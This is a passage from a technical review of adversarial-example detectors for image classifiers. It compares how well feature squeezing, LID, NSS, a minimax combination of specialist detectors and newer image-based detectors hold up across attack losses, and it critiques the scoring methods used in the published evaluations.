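A lower score for near-ties cannot be the whole explanation, though. At the largest L1 budget, FS had to flag 68% of clean images to catch 95% of the Gini attacks, so its threshold was below the scores of most clean images. Those scores are probably far below 1, because a score of 1 means squeezing moved half of the probability to other classes. Squeezing must therefore have barely changed the classifier's output on some Gini examples. These examples may lie in a region where the classifier spreads its probability over many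 classes and a small change has little effect. Or a large step may have carried them well into the wrong class before the gradient reversed.

LID probably detects Gini examples better than cross-entropy ones because the activations for an undecided prediction tend to lie between the groups for different classes. No clean image is then especially close, which gives a high LID score. A cross-entropy example can instead land among the clean images of the wrong class, where its neighbours look normal.

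This depends on the budget. The next table gives AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 at five of the L2 budgets, with cross-entropy first and Gini second in each cell.

| L2 budget | FS | LID | KD-BU | NSS | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 74.6 / 68.9 | 67.5 / 77.8 | 59.0 / 68.2 | 49.5 / 49.5 | 42.6 / 43.8 |
| 0.25 | 87.3 / 74.7 | 62.0 / 84.1 | 54.2 / 70.5 | 55.9 / 55.9 | 47.3 / 45.6 |
| 0.5 | 96.2 / 75.7 | 66.1 / 91.0 | 66.8 / 75.4 | 68.3 / 69.0 | 50.7 / 50.5 |
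| 1 | 99.0 / 71.2 | 86.0 / 93.4 | 94.4 / 77.1 | 84.4 / 79.3 | 53.7 / 54.4 |
| 2 | 99.3 / 71.1 | 96.3 / 93.4 | 99.8 / 77.1 | 96.8 / 79.5 | 67.2 / 54.5 |

As the budget grows, the cross-entropy scores of LID and KD-BU first fall and then rise steeply. This is the pattern predicted in the previous section for attacks that overshoot the wrong class. Overshooting may not be the only cause, because a larger budget also increases the perturbation and lets the attack succeed on more images. But neither change readily explains why detection gets worse at first.

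LID detects Gini attacks better than cross-entropy attacks only at small budgets. At an L2 budget of 2, LID did slightly better on cross-entropy attacks, and KD-BU did much better on them. When set to catch 95% of attacks, KD-BU wrongly flagged almost no clean images for cross-entropy, but 91.9% of them for Gini. The L∞ results follow the same pattern, with LID scoring higher on Gini at the two smallest budgets and lower at the other four.

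Between L2 budgets of 1 and 2, no detector's score on the Gini attack changed by more than 0.2 points, and the attack's success rate did not change. Over the same range, NSS and MagNet, which respond mainly to the perturbation, both improved by more than 12 points on the cross-entropy attack. This is good evidence that the Gini search stopped using the extra budget, as expected if the gradient reverses at the boundary.

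### Cross-entropy, KL and Fisher–Rao usually look alike

Under L1 and L2 on CIFAR-10, each detector's average AUROC differed by at most 0.7 points across these three losses. The earlier derivation predicts this for a classifier that is confident about clean images.

The KL and Fisher–Rao attacks succeeded on far fewer images than cross-entropy did, but when they caused an error, all five detectors responded to the resulting example much as they did to a cross-entropy example. The random start therefore seems to affect whether these attacks succeed more than what their successful examples look like.

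Both detectors scored lowest on cross-entropy attacks under L∞. LID scored 75.7% on cross-entropy, 79.9% on KL and 82.0% on Fisher–Rao, while FS scored 73.0%, 77.5% and 75.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, which groups several L∞ attacks and requires the detector to catch every successful one. At the smallest budget, an average of 2.76 of the three cross-entropy attacks succeeded, compared with 1.86 for KL and 1.53 for Fisher–Rao. The detector therefore had more cross-entropy examples to catch, which would lower its score on that loss even if each example were equally easy to detect.

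NSS behaved differently at the largest L∞ budget, 0.5. Its AUROC was 99.7% on cross-entropy and KL but only 85.7% on Fisher–Rao and 86.2% on Gini. For the last two losses, its false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 100%. At least one image in twenty must therefore have had a successful attack that NSS scored no higher than practically every clean image, a problem the AUROC alone does not reveal.

### Detectors trained on a named loss

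*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, a 2023 follow-up by Granese and colleagues, tests transfer between losses more directly. They trained four small detectors on the logits of a ResNet-18. Each detector learned from clean images and PGD examples made with one of the four losses, at an L∞ budget of 0.125 on CIFAR-10.

The Gini-trained detector caught none of the examples that PGD made with the Fisher–Rao distance at an L1 budget of 40. This is probably because it had learned to flag undecided predictions, while the Fisher–Rao attack produced confident errors, whose logits can look like those of confident correct predictions. The test also changed the norm for all four detectors, but Granese and colleagues report such a collapse only for the Gini-trained one.

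Training a detector on the same loss as the attack did not guarantee good detection either. When FGSM replaced PGD, still with the Fisher–Rao distance but at an L∞ budget of 0.5, the detector trained on cross-entropy did worst, and those trained on KL and Fisher–Rao also did poorly. FGSM and PGD can produce very different logits with the same loss, as the energy measurements showed for cross-entropy. A detector trained on one loss may therefore have learned features specific to the optimiser.

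### How worst-case scoring works

An attacker needs only one altered image that fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Granese and colleagues account for this in their scoring by grouping all the attacks on an image that share a norm and a budget. They discard the attacks that don't fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector catches all the rest. Each clean image counts once.

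Suppose we attack five images with cross-entropy and Gini, and the detector flags any score above 0.5.

| Image | Score, cross-entropy | Score, Gini | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | detected |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | missed |
| C | 0.9 | attack failed | detected |
| D | 0.7 | attack failed | detected |
| E | attack failed | attack failed | left out |

The detector catches all four cross-entropy examples and one of the two Gini examples. Its worst-case detection rate is 3 out of 4, because only B has a successful attack that it misses.

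The same rule works for AUROC if each image gets the lowest score among its successful attacks. Images A to D then score 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7. If the clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the AUROC is 100% for cross-entropy, 75% for Gini and 87.5% in the worst case.

### Why the worst case can look better than a single loss

In the example, the worst-case score is higher than the Gini score because the two scores cover different images, even though worst-case scoring can't make detection easier for any given image. The Gini attack failed on C and D, so its score depends only on A and B. The worst-case score also includes C and D, on which the detector did well. On A and B alone, the worst-case score would be 75%, the same as the Gini score.

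The FS results on CIFAR-10 show this selection effect. Under L1, FS had an average AUROC of 73.5% on Gini and 75.4% in the worst case. At a budget of 40, they were 71.4% and 74.6%. Gini fooled the classifier on 70% of images at that budget and cross-entropy on 95%, so on at least a quarter of the images, Gini failed but another attack succeeded. If FS matched its Gini score on the images Gini fooled and caught every attack on the images that only other attacks fooled, its worst-case AUROC would be about 79%. The reported 74.6% is well within that limit.

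Granese and colleagues give the same explanation for these apparently impossible results, but their printed formula for true positives does not match it. That formula counts an image as detected only if every attack on it succeeded and the detector caught them all. The formula for false negatives requires just one successful attack that the detector missed. Images C and D fit neither definition, so they would not be counted.

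Under the printed formulas, the worst-case score could never be higher than the score for a single loss. Every image that counts as detected under them would also count as detected under Gini alone, and every image missed under Gini would still count as missed. But FS scores higher in the worst case than under Gini at all seven L1 budgets, so the published results must follow the written description instead. Anyone reimplementing the evaluation should do the same.

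Reporting the number of images used to compute each score would make the selection effect visible. A second score, computed only on images where every loss succeeded, would remove the effect. On that common set, the worst-case score cannot be higher than any single-loss score. But the common set leaves out the images that are hardest to attack, so an evaluation needs both scores.

### More attacks lower the score, even without new losses

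The gap between single-loss and worst-case scores reflects more than the effect of the loss. At an L1 budget of 20, LID scored at least 65.4% on each loss but only 37.5% in the worst case. Three of the four losses gave almost identical scores, and LID detected the fourth well. Much of the drop probably comes from giving the detector more chances to make a mistake.

If a detector catches each attack with 90% probability and its mistakes are independent, it catches all four of four attacks only 66% of the time, whether they use different losses or the same loss with different random starts. *MEAD* does not run cross-entropy four times and apply the same worst-case rule, which would show whether the score falls because of the different losses or the number of attacks. If the score fell just as far, the additional losses would have contributed little.

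The chance level for worst-case AUROC also falls as the number of attacks grows. If a detector gives every input an independent random score and each image has n successful attacks, its worst-case AUROC is the probability that all n attacked versions score higher than a random clean image, which is 1/(n + 1). That is 50% for one attack, 20% for four and about 8% for twelve.

KD-BU is a poor detector on Granese and colleagues' results, but a worst-case score below 50% does not show that it is worse than guessing. They describe it as worse than a random detector in most settings because many of its scores are below 50%. Under L∞, its worst-case average was 36.8%, but each image had at least eight successful attacks on average, and a detector that gave each attack an independent random score would get about 11%. A real detector's scores for several versions of one image are usually related,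 so the right baseline lies somewhere between 11% and 50%.

Comparisons between norms have the same problem. Each L1 group has four attacks, while the L∞ groups on CIFAR-10 have 12 or 13. Granese and colleagues point this out when they explain why L∞ attacks were hardest to detect. A fair comparison would require the same number of successful attacks per image for each norm.

The L∞ result for NSS at a budget of 0.125, where the group includes Square Attack, needs particular caution. NSS has an AUROC of 9.4% there for every loss and in the worst case, compared with 96.0% to 99.7% at the next smaller and larger budgets. Square Attack seems to have succeeded on only about a third of the images, judging by how much it added to the success counts. If NSS did as well on the other images as it did at neighbouring budgets, its score with cross-entropy should have been about 60% or more. The 9.4%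 may therefore be for Square Attack alone. Excluding this budget raises the worst-case average for NSS under L∞ from 71.9% to 84.4%.

### Comparing losses at the same budget or the same success rate

When a limit on visible change defines the threat, it is natural to compare losses at the same budget. But if the losses then succeed at different rates, the scores cover different images. The alternative is to adjust the budgets until the success rates match, as in the experiment with two clouds. The perturbations then differ in size, and a detector may respond to that difference.

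The L1 results of Granese and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two approaches on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table lists cross-entropy first and Gini second.

| Comparison | L1 budget | Success rate | AUROC, FS | AUROC, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same budget | 5 / 5 | 45% / 27% | 76.5 / 68.2 | 66.2 / 77.9 |
| Same budget | 10 / 10 | 81% / 47% | 88.3 / 74.8 | 62.3 / 84.3 |
| Similar success | 5 / 10 | 45% / 47% | 76.5 / 74.8 | 66.2 / 84.3 |
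| Roughly similar success | 10 / 40 | 81% / 70% | 88.3 / 71.4 | 62.3 / 93.3 |

When both losses succeed on a little under half of the images, FS's performance differs between them by less than 2 points, compared with 8 to 14 points at equal budgets. LID's difference grows to 18 points. At higher success rates, both detectors show large differences. Unequal success therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the detectors, but FS's difference depends strongly on how the comparison is set up.

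FS may do equally well at the lower success rate because few cross-entropy attacks have gone far past the boundary. With two classes, PGD takes the same steps under cross-entropy and Gini until it crosses the boundary. If the attacker stopped at the first error, both losses would produce the same example, so no detector could tell the two attacks apart. With more classes, the paths can differ earlier, but most of the difference should still arise after the crossing.

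An evaluation should therefore state when its attacks stop. Running each attack twice, once until the first misclassification and once for all its steps, would show how much of a detector's sensitivity comes from the steps after the attack crosses the decision boundary. Recording the actual size of each perturbation would also help, because a Gini attack may use only part of its budget.

### Other data sets and newer networks

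The contrast between FS and LID only partly holds on MNIST. The average AUROC of FS under L1 stayed within 0.3 points across all four losses, while LID again did best on Gini (90.4%, versus 83.7% for cross-entropy). Although the FS averages are nearly equal, the results change with the budget, shown here with cross-entropy first and Gini second.

| L1 budget on MNIST | Success rate | AUROC, FS | AUROC, LID |
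|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% / 3% | 76.8 / 73.0 | 86.8 / 89.4 |
| 20 | 58% / 22% | 92.3 / 90.8 | 83.8 / 90.1 |
| 40 | 85% / 54% | 82.5 / 90.8 | 77.5 / 93.8 |

At the largest budget, FS detected Gini attacks better than cross-entropy attacks, the reverse of its result on CIFAR-10. This is probably because cross-entropy had pushed some digits so far into the wrong class that squeezing no longer restored the original prediction. On CIFAR-10, the L1 perturbations were small enough for squeezing to keep working. Even the largest L1 budget, 40, is less than half the L1 size of changing every pixel value by 8/255. FS's weakness against Gini was therefore found on one network under certain budgets and does not hold in general.

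MagNet's L1 results on MNIST show little about the effect of the loss, because its AUROC was at least 99.2% on every loss from a budget of 10 upwards, which leaves almost no room for a difference. Its CIFAR-10 results show equally little for the opposite reason, as its scores there were near chance.

The 2023 follow-up adds results on SVHN. NSS had the best overall worst-case score on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on SVHN. At an L2 budget of 2, its worst-case AUROC was 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and 49.8% on SVHN. Granese and colleagues had retrained NSS for SVHN with a larger L∞ budget, so the data set was not the only change. Because the worst-case scores combine all four losses, we cannot tell from them which loss caused the drop.

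The follow-up does not independently replicate *MEAD*. The two papers share researchers, the follow-up attacks another ResNet-18, and its NSS scores on CIFAR-10 are identical to the earlier ones. Neither paper tests a vision transformer, a large ImageNet classifier or a network trained to resist attacks, so their results don't show whether the same detectors would fail on newer models. On a robust network, cross-entropy attacks often barely reach the decision boundary within the budget. The difference between cross-entropy and Gini examples should then be smaller, which one could test by repeating the L2 comparison on ordinary and robust versions of the same network.

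## Can a detector be made to hold across attack losses?

Developers can make a detector less dependent on the attack loss by training it on several losses, by combining detectors that each specialise in one loss, or by measuring something that requires few or no adversarial examples. Combining specialists has the most direct evidence, because Granese and colleagues tested the combination against four losses with the optimiser and budget fixed. The combination still fails on attacks that none of the specialists recognise.

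### Training on several losses

Mixed training spreads a detector's attention over more kinds of example, which can weaken it on each one. Suppose half of the training images are clean and the other half come equally from four attack losses. The best possible detector then estimates the probability of an attack as

A / (A + C)

where C is how common clean images are in the region around the input, and A is the average of the same quantity for the four losses. Take a region where Gini examples are twice as common as clean images and the other losses place no examples. A detector trained on Gini alone gives 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, and flags the input. For the mixed detector, A is only 2/4, so the probability is 0.33 and the input passes. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms elsewhere.

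Training a detector on equal numbers of adversarial examples from each loss can still overrepresent one kind of example. On a confident classifier, cross-entropy, KL divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance produce similar examples, so if a detector is trained equally on those three and Gini, three quarters of its adversarial examples are of one kind. Developers could correct for this by weighting the losses according to how different their examples are.

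Two experiments described earlier show this kind of trade-off. In the experiment with two clouds of points, the detector trained on a mix of losses did worse on each loss than the detector trained on that loss alone. In Ozbulak and colleagues' tests, mixed training helped a small network on cross-entropy examples but hurt it on high-confidence ones.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) found no trade-off between covering several attacks and detecting each one accurately. Its detector turns each pass through a classifier into a graph whose nodes are the active units or channels and whose edges carry the weights that connect them. A second network learns to separate the graphs of clean images from those of attacked ones. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, detectors trained and tested on a single attack were 96.75% to 99% accurate. One detector trained on all six attacks scored 99.75% or 100% on each.

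The improvement may have come from extra training data. Each single-attack detector learned from 800 attacked images, and pooling six attacks can supply several times as many. The task was also easy, because the budget went up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. With changes that large, different attacks may leave similar traces in the network. A fair test of mixed training would keep the number of examples constant and use a smaller budget.

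### Combining specialists

Granese and colleagues keep the specialists separate and combine their answers for each image. They use the four small logit-based detectors from the previous section, one for each loss, and each returns a probability that the image has been attacked. Write a_k for the answer of detector k and q for the combined answer. If detector k were right, the expected logarithmic loss from reporting q would be

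−a_k · log q − (1 − a_k) · log(1 − q)

which is the cross-entropy between the two answers. Nobody knows in advance which detector to trust, so the method looks for the q that makes the largest of the four cross-entropies as small as possible. This is a minimax problem, and it has a separate solution for each image.

The researchers replace this problem with an upper bound because they consider it intractable. With only two outcomes, attacked or clean, the original problem is easy to solve, but the solution is often useless. At q = 0.5, the cross-entropy is log 2 whatever a detector's output. If one detector's output is above 0.5 and another's is below, moving q in either direction raises the cross-entropy for one of them, so the solution is exactly 0.5, however confident the detectors are.

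The upper bound avoids this. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the detector's own answer plus the KL divergence between that answer and q. The largest sum cannot exceed the largest entropy plus the largest divergence, and only the divergence depends on q. The method therefore minimises

max over detectors k of KL(a_k, q)

or, in words, it keeps the combined answer as close as possible to the detector that disagrees with it most.

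A standard theorem for such problems lets the researchers choose weights for the detectors first and q second. For any fixed weights w_k, the q with the lowest average divergence is the weighted average

q = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + w_3·a_3 + w_4·a_4

The method then picks the weights that make this lowest average as large as possible. This maximises the mutual information between the choice of detector and its output, which is high when the detectors disagree strongly. A general-purpose optimiser solves the problem separately for every image, starting from weights of 0.25 each. The combined detector flags the image if q is above a chosen threshold.

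### Two detectors that disagree

Suppose the detector trained on cross-entropy gives an image a 0.95 probability of being attacked and the one trained on Gini gives it 0.30. If the combined probability q is the plain average, 0.625, its divergence is 0.297 from the first answer and 0.217 from the second, so it is too far from the first. Raising q to 0.653 makes both divergences 0.259, and moving it in either direction from there would increase one of them. This q is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.54 on the first detector and 0.46 on the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the image is flagged.

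A confident detector pulls q towards its own score even when it is wrong. If the detector that recognises the attack gives only 0.60 and the other gives 0.02, q is 0.27, below the plain average of 0.31, and the attack goes undetected.

The exact solution of the mixture of experts is a compromise between the highest and lowest detector outputs. For a fixed q, divergence grows ever faster as an output moves away from q, so the largest divergence always belongs to one of these two. Any detector in between gets a weight of zero. In the example, three detectors at 0.95 and one at 0.30 therefore give 0.653, the same as one detector at each value.

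That compromise has a formula. If a is the lowest answer and b the highest,

log( q / (1 − q) ) = (entropy of a − entropy of b) / (b − a)

where the entropy of a means that of the two probabilities a and 1 − a. Using the formula would remove the need for a numerical search, which made evaluation slow. Granese and colleagues report 95 seconds for one attack, against 20 for NSS, the detector based on pixel statistics.

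The formula also shows how the method can work when one specialist fails completely. On a clean image, all four detectors should give low outputs, so q is low. If an attack fools the Gini-trained detector but the others give outputs near 1, the outputs range from about 0 to about 1 and q is near 0.5. A threshold below 0.5 separates the two cases, so the method treats strong disagreement between detectors as a sign of an attack.

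### Results against four losses

The table gives AUROC in percent for the combined detector and NSS, using worst-case scoring over all the attacks at each budget. The values are averages over the PGD budgets for L1 and L2, and over all the attack groups for L∞. The SVHN specialists were trained at an L∞ budget of 0.25, twice the CIFAR-10 budget.

| Data set and norm | Combined, average | Combined, range | NSS, average |
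|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 76.6 | 56.8–92.1 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 76.7 | 57.1–91.9 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 89.0 | 80.0–95.9 | 71.9 |
| SVHN, L1 | 82.9 | 73.0–92.0 | 38.5 |
| SVHN, L2 | 84.7 | 74.0–94.9 | 41.2 |
| SVHN, L∞ | 88.9 | 81.4–92.9 | 58.0 |

The combined detector has the higher average in every row, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Its biggest reported gain over NSS, 79.5 points, comes from the L∞ group in which NSS scored 9.4%. The paper lists the same 9.4% for Square Attack alone, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that the figure does not describe the whole group. Without that group's budget, the combined detector's lead under L∞ on CIFAR-10 falls from 17 points to less than 5.

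Some of the SVHN results for NSS cannot be right. At an L∞ budget of 0.0625, the paper reports an AUROC of 88.9% for NSS and a false positive rate of 0.7% when it catches 95% of attacks. A detector with those rates must have an AUROC of at least 94%. The combined detector's figures don't contradict each other in this way.

Under L1 on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing competes better with the combined detector than NSS does. Its worst-case average in *MEAD* was only about a point lower than the combined detector's, and it needs no attacked examples.

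Granese and colleagues also tested one loss at a time. Every column below uses PGD with the same L1 budget on CIFAR-10, so only the loss differs between columns.

| L1 budget | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 80.7 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 86.9 | 56.8 |
| 20 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 78.7 |
| 40 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 92.7 | 92.1 |

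At a budget of 10, the combined detector still scores 24 points higher on Gini than on cross-entropy. At a budget of 40, it does better on cross-entropy. To catch 95% of attacks at that budget, it wrongly flags 1% of clean images for cross-entropy and 27.4% for Gini. Combining specialists therefore makes complete failures less likely but doesn't make performance equal across losses. A detector can also perform equally poorly on every loss, as NSS did at a budget of 10, where it scored about 57% on all four.

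Detection depends on the specialists' training budget as well as their training loss, so a set that covers several losses can still detect attacks poorly at some budgets. Against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.5, the worst-case AUROC was 94.6% for specialists trained at 0.125, but only 58.3% for those trained at 0.03125.

In the paper's plots, the combined detector also does better than each specialist against the grouped attacks, but the paper does not compare it with a plain average of the four answers or with one detector trained on all four losses. We therefore cannot tell whether the improvement comes from the minimax weights or from having four detectors. In both worked examples, the weighted answer was within 0.04 of the plain average, so the weights may add little.

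### What the guarantee covers

The method's guarantee limits how far the combined answer can be from the specialists' answers, which may be wrong. The combined answer is a weighted average, so it lies between the specialists' lowest and highest answers. If all four specialists give an attacked image a 0.05 probability of being adversarial, the combined answer is 0.05 whatever the weights. The guarantee is therefore useful only for attacks that at least one specialist can recognise.

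The combined detector did little better than chance against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, with an AUROC of 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 54.2% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, adding NSS as a fifth detector raised the AUROC only to 54.1%, while adding feature squeezing raised it to 86.4%, so feature squeezing must have supplied information that the original four lacked. The researchers do not explain why the original four did so much better against DeepFool (81.9%), which also stops close to a decision boundary.

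Attacks that use a loss outside the training set are also harder to detect. In another experiment, the researchers replaced their usual attacks with four based on AutoAttack: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, AUROC fell from 95.9% to 76.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 8.8% to 60.0%. The new group had at most four attacks per image instead of twelve, so the drop cannot be due to the detector having more chances to fail. But the paper gives only one score for the whole group, so FAB could be responsible instead of DLR.

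Adding specialists can make detection worse. The exact solution uses only the highest and lowest scores, so a new detector changes the result only by extending that range. One that gives clean images high scores will cause false alarms even if the other detectors score those images low. Granese and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with one of the detectors. Under the formula, a single detector that always outputs 1 keeps q at 0.5 or above for every image.

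An attacker who knows which detector is in use poses a harder test than one who only changes the loss.

### Detectors that look at the image

Another way to make a detector depend less on the attack loss is to ignore the classifier's output. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) describes a detector that reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, and two its edges and texture. The last measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small separate classifier then uses these numbers to label the image as clean or attacked.

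This method still needs attacked examples for training, but they can come from a different attack than the one it has to detect. The tests used FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Each detector was trained on one of the four, then tested on the other three and on a mixture of all four. The table gives each detector's average accuracy and AUROC across these tests, in percent.

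| Training attack | Support vector machine | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.6 / 98.7 | 92.4 / 99.4 |
| PGD | 97.3 / 98.4 | 94.7 / 99.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.0 / 98.4 | 95.5 / 99.7 |
| DAmageNet | 97.9 / 98.7 | 98.1 / 99.9 |

Yang and colleagues call XGBoost the best overall. It has a higher AUROC than the support vector machine, but its average accuracy is lower, 95.2% against 96.9%. This difference between the measures matters when the attack changes. A small neural network trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack had an AUROC of 99.2% on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 86.2%. It still nearly always scored attacked images above clean ones, but its learned threshold was in the wrong place. AUROC does not reveal that problem, so cross-attack tests should also report results at a threshold fixed during training.

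The paper's theoretical argument does not guarantee transfer. It proves that a linear boundary can separate a clean image from its attacked version if their features differ enough. But the proof uses a new boundary for each pair of images, while a detector needs one boundary that works for every pair.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, June 2026) presents A4D, a method that detects attacks without training on attacked images. A4D uses CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space, to measure how closely an image matches ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It computes these ten similarities for 200 clean images and finds the direction in which the similarities vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction.

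The next table shows AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet, with the lowest and highest results over four classifiers.

| Attack | Limit on the change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ budget of 8/255 | 93.8–99.6 |
| PGD | L∞ budget of 8/255 | 95.4–99.7 |
| Basic iterative method | L∞ budget of 8/255 | 83.2–99.4 |
| AutoAttack | L∞ budget of 8/255 | 96.8–99.8 |
| Square Attack | L∞ budget of 8/255 | 93.6–98.2 |
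| Carlini and Wagner | seeks a small L2 change | 62.8–86.3 |
| DeepFool | seeks a small L2 change | 63.5–85.6 |

Krakover and colleagues attribute the weak results in the last two rows to the shape of the perturbations, which follow the edges in the image, while those of the other attacks look more like noise. Perturbation size is an equally good explanation, because the attacks in those two rows search for small changes instead of using a fixed budget. Scaling all the perturbations to the same L2 size before measuring detection could separate the two explanations.

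The "zero-shot" method is not fully independent of attacks, because the researchers used a validation set that included attacked images to choose the captions and how to combine them. For DeiT-Small, one of the four classifiers, the main results are identical to those on the validation set, so they are not an independent test.

FeatureLens detected Carlini and Wagner's attack with at least 98.4% accuracy when trained on it, but A4D had difficulty with that attack, and a simple noise measurement in the A4D study scored about 50% on the same kind of attack. The attack settings used for FeatureLens may have left larger changes in the images, or its detector may have learned some other difference between the clean and attacked files, such as how they had been resized or saved. Passing the clean images through the same software without attacking them would test the second explanation.

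### Changing the attack is not the same as changing the loss

The cross-attack tests of FeatureLens and A4D vary the named attack, and with it the optimiser, the norm or the perturbation size. High scores on several attacks can show that a detector transfers between them, but not that it will hold when only the loss changes. FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method usually all use cross-entropy. Standard AutoAttack adds less variety than its four attacks suggest, because each later attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to make the network misclassify. On an ordinary network, the first attack, which uses cross-entropy, usually leaves few images for the others.

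In the A4D results, detection differed between two attacks that use the same loss. On the ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier, AUROC was 95.4% for PGD and 83.2% for the basic iterative method, although both maximise cross-entropy with the same budget and step size. PGD's random start is the likely cause, because it adds noise to the whole image and the captions describe noise.

Detectors that use only the image may still depend less on the loss, as NSS did in *MEAD*. FeatureLens also seems to respond to the size of the change. On images altered to make a vision-language model follow harmful requests, its accuracy rose from 86.8% at a budget of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit. A direct test would run PGD at 8/255 with cross-entropy, a margin loss and Gini impurity, and score the same detector on each.

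NeuroTrace's transfer test has the same limitation. Ben Hmida and Khan trained on attacks with access to the network's internals and tested on attacks without it, then did the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%. The attacks included PGD and APGD with DLR, but these two differ in optimiser as well as loss. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 attacked and 30 clean images, and a detector that misses 10% of attacks would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

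The newest of these detectors, from *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026), comes with a theory that does not depend on the loss. It compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is the space of a network's internal features. The other contains images whose pixel values have been rounded up or down to prime numbers according to a secret key. With two decimal places, for example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. An attack should move the image far in the first space and little in the second. The detector summarises the mismatch in six numbers and passes them to a support vector machine.

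The theoretical bounds on how far apart an attacked image's neighbours can be depend on the largest pixel change and whether the predicted label is wrong, but not on the attack loss. They are therefore the same for two attacks that match on both. The detector may still respond differently to those attacks, because their losses can move the image to different places in feature space.

The prime numbers may contribute less to detection than the name suggests. With four decimal places, a setting the paper uses as an example, the largest gap between neighbouring primes is 36, so rounding changes a pixel's brightness by at most about 0.0036. That is less than one step on the 0–255 scale, while a common attack budget is eight steps. The rounded image is therefore almost identical to the original, and the detector is in effect close to comparing ordinary pixels with network features. Kaul and colleagues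 report strong detection across many types of attack. One could repeat those tests with unrounded pixels to see whether the rounding helps, and then vary only the loss.
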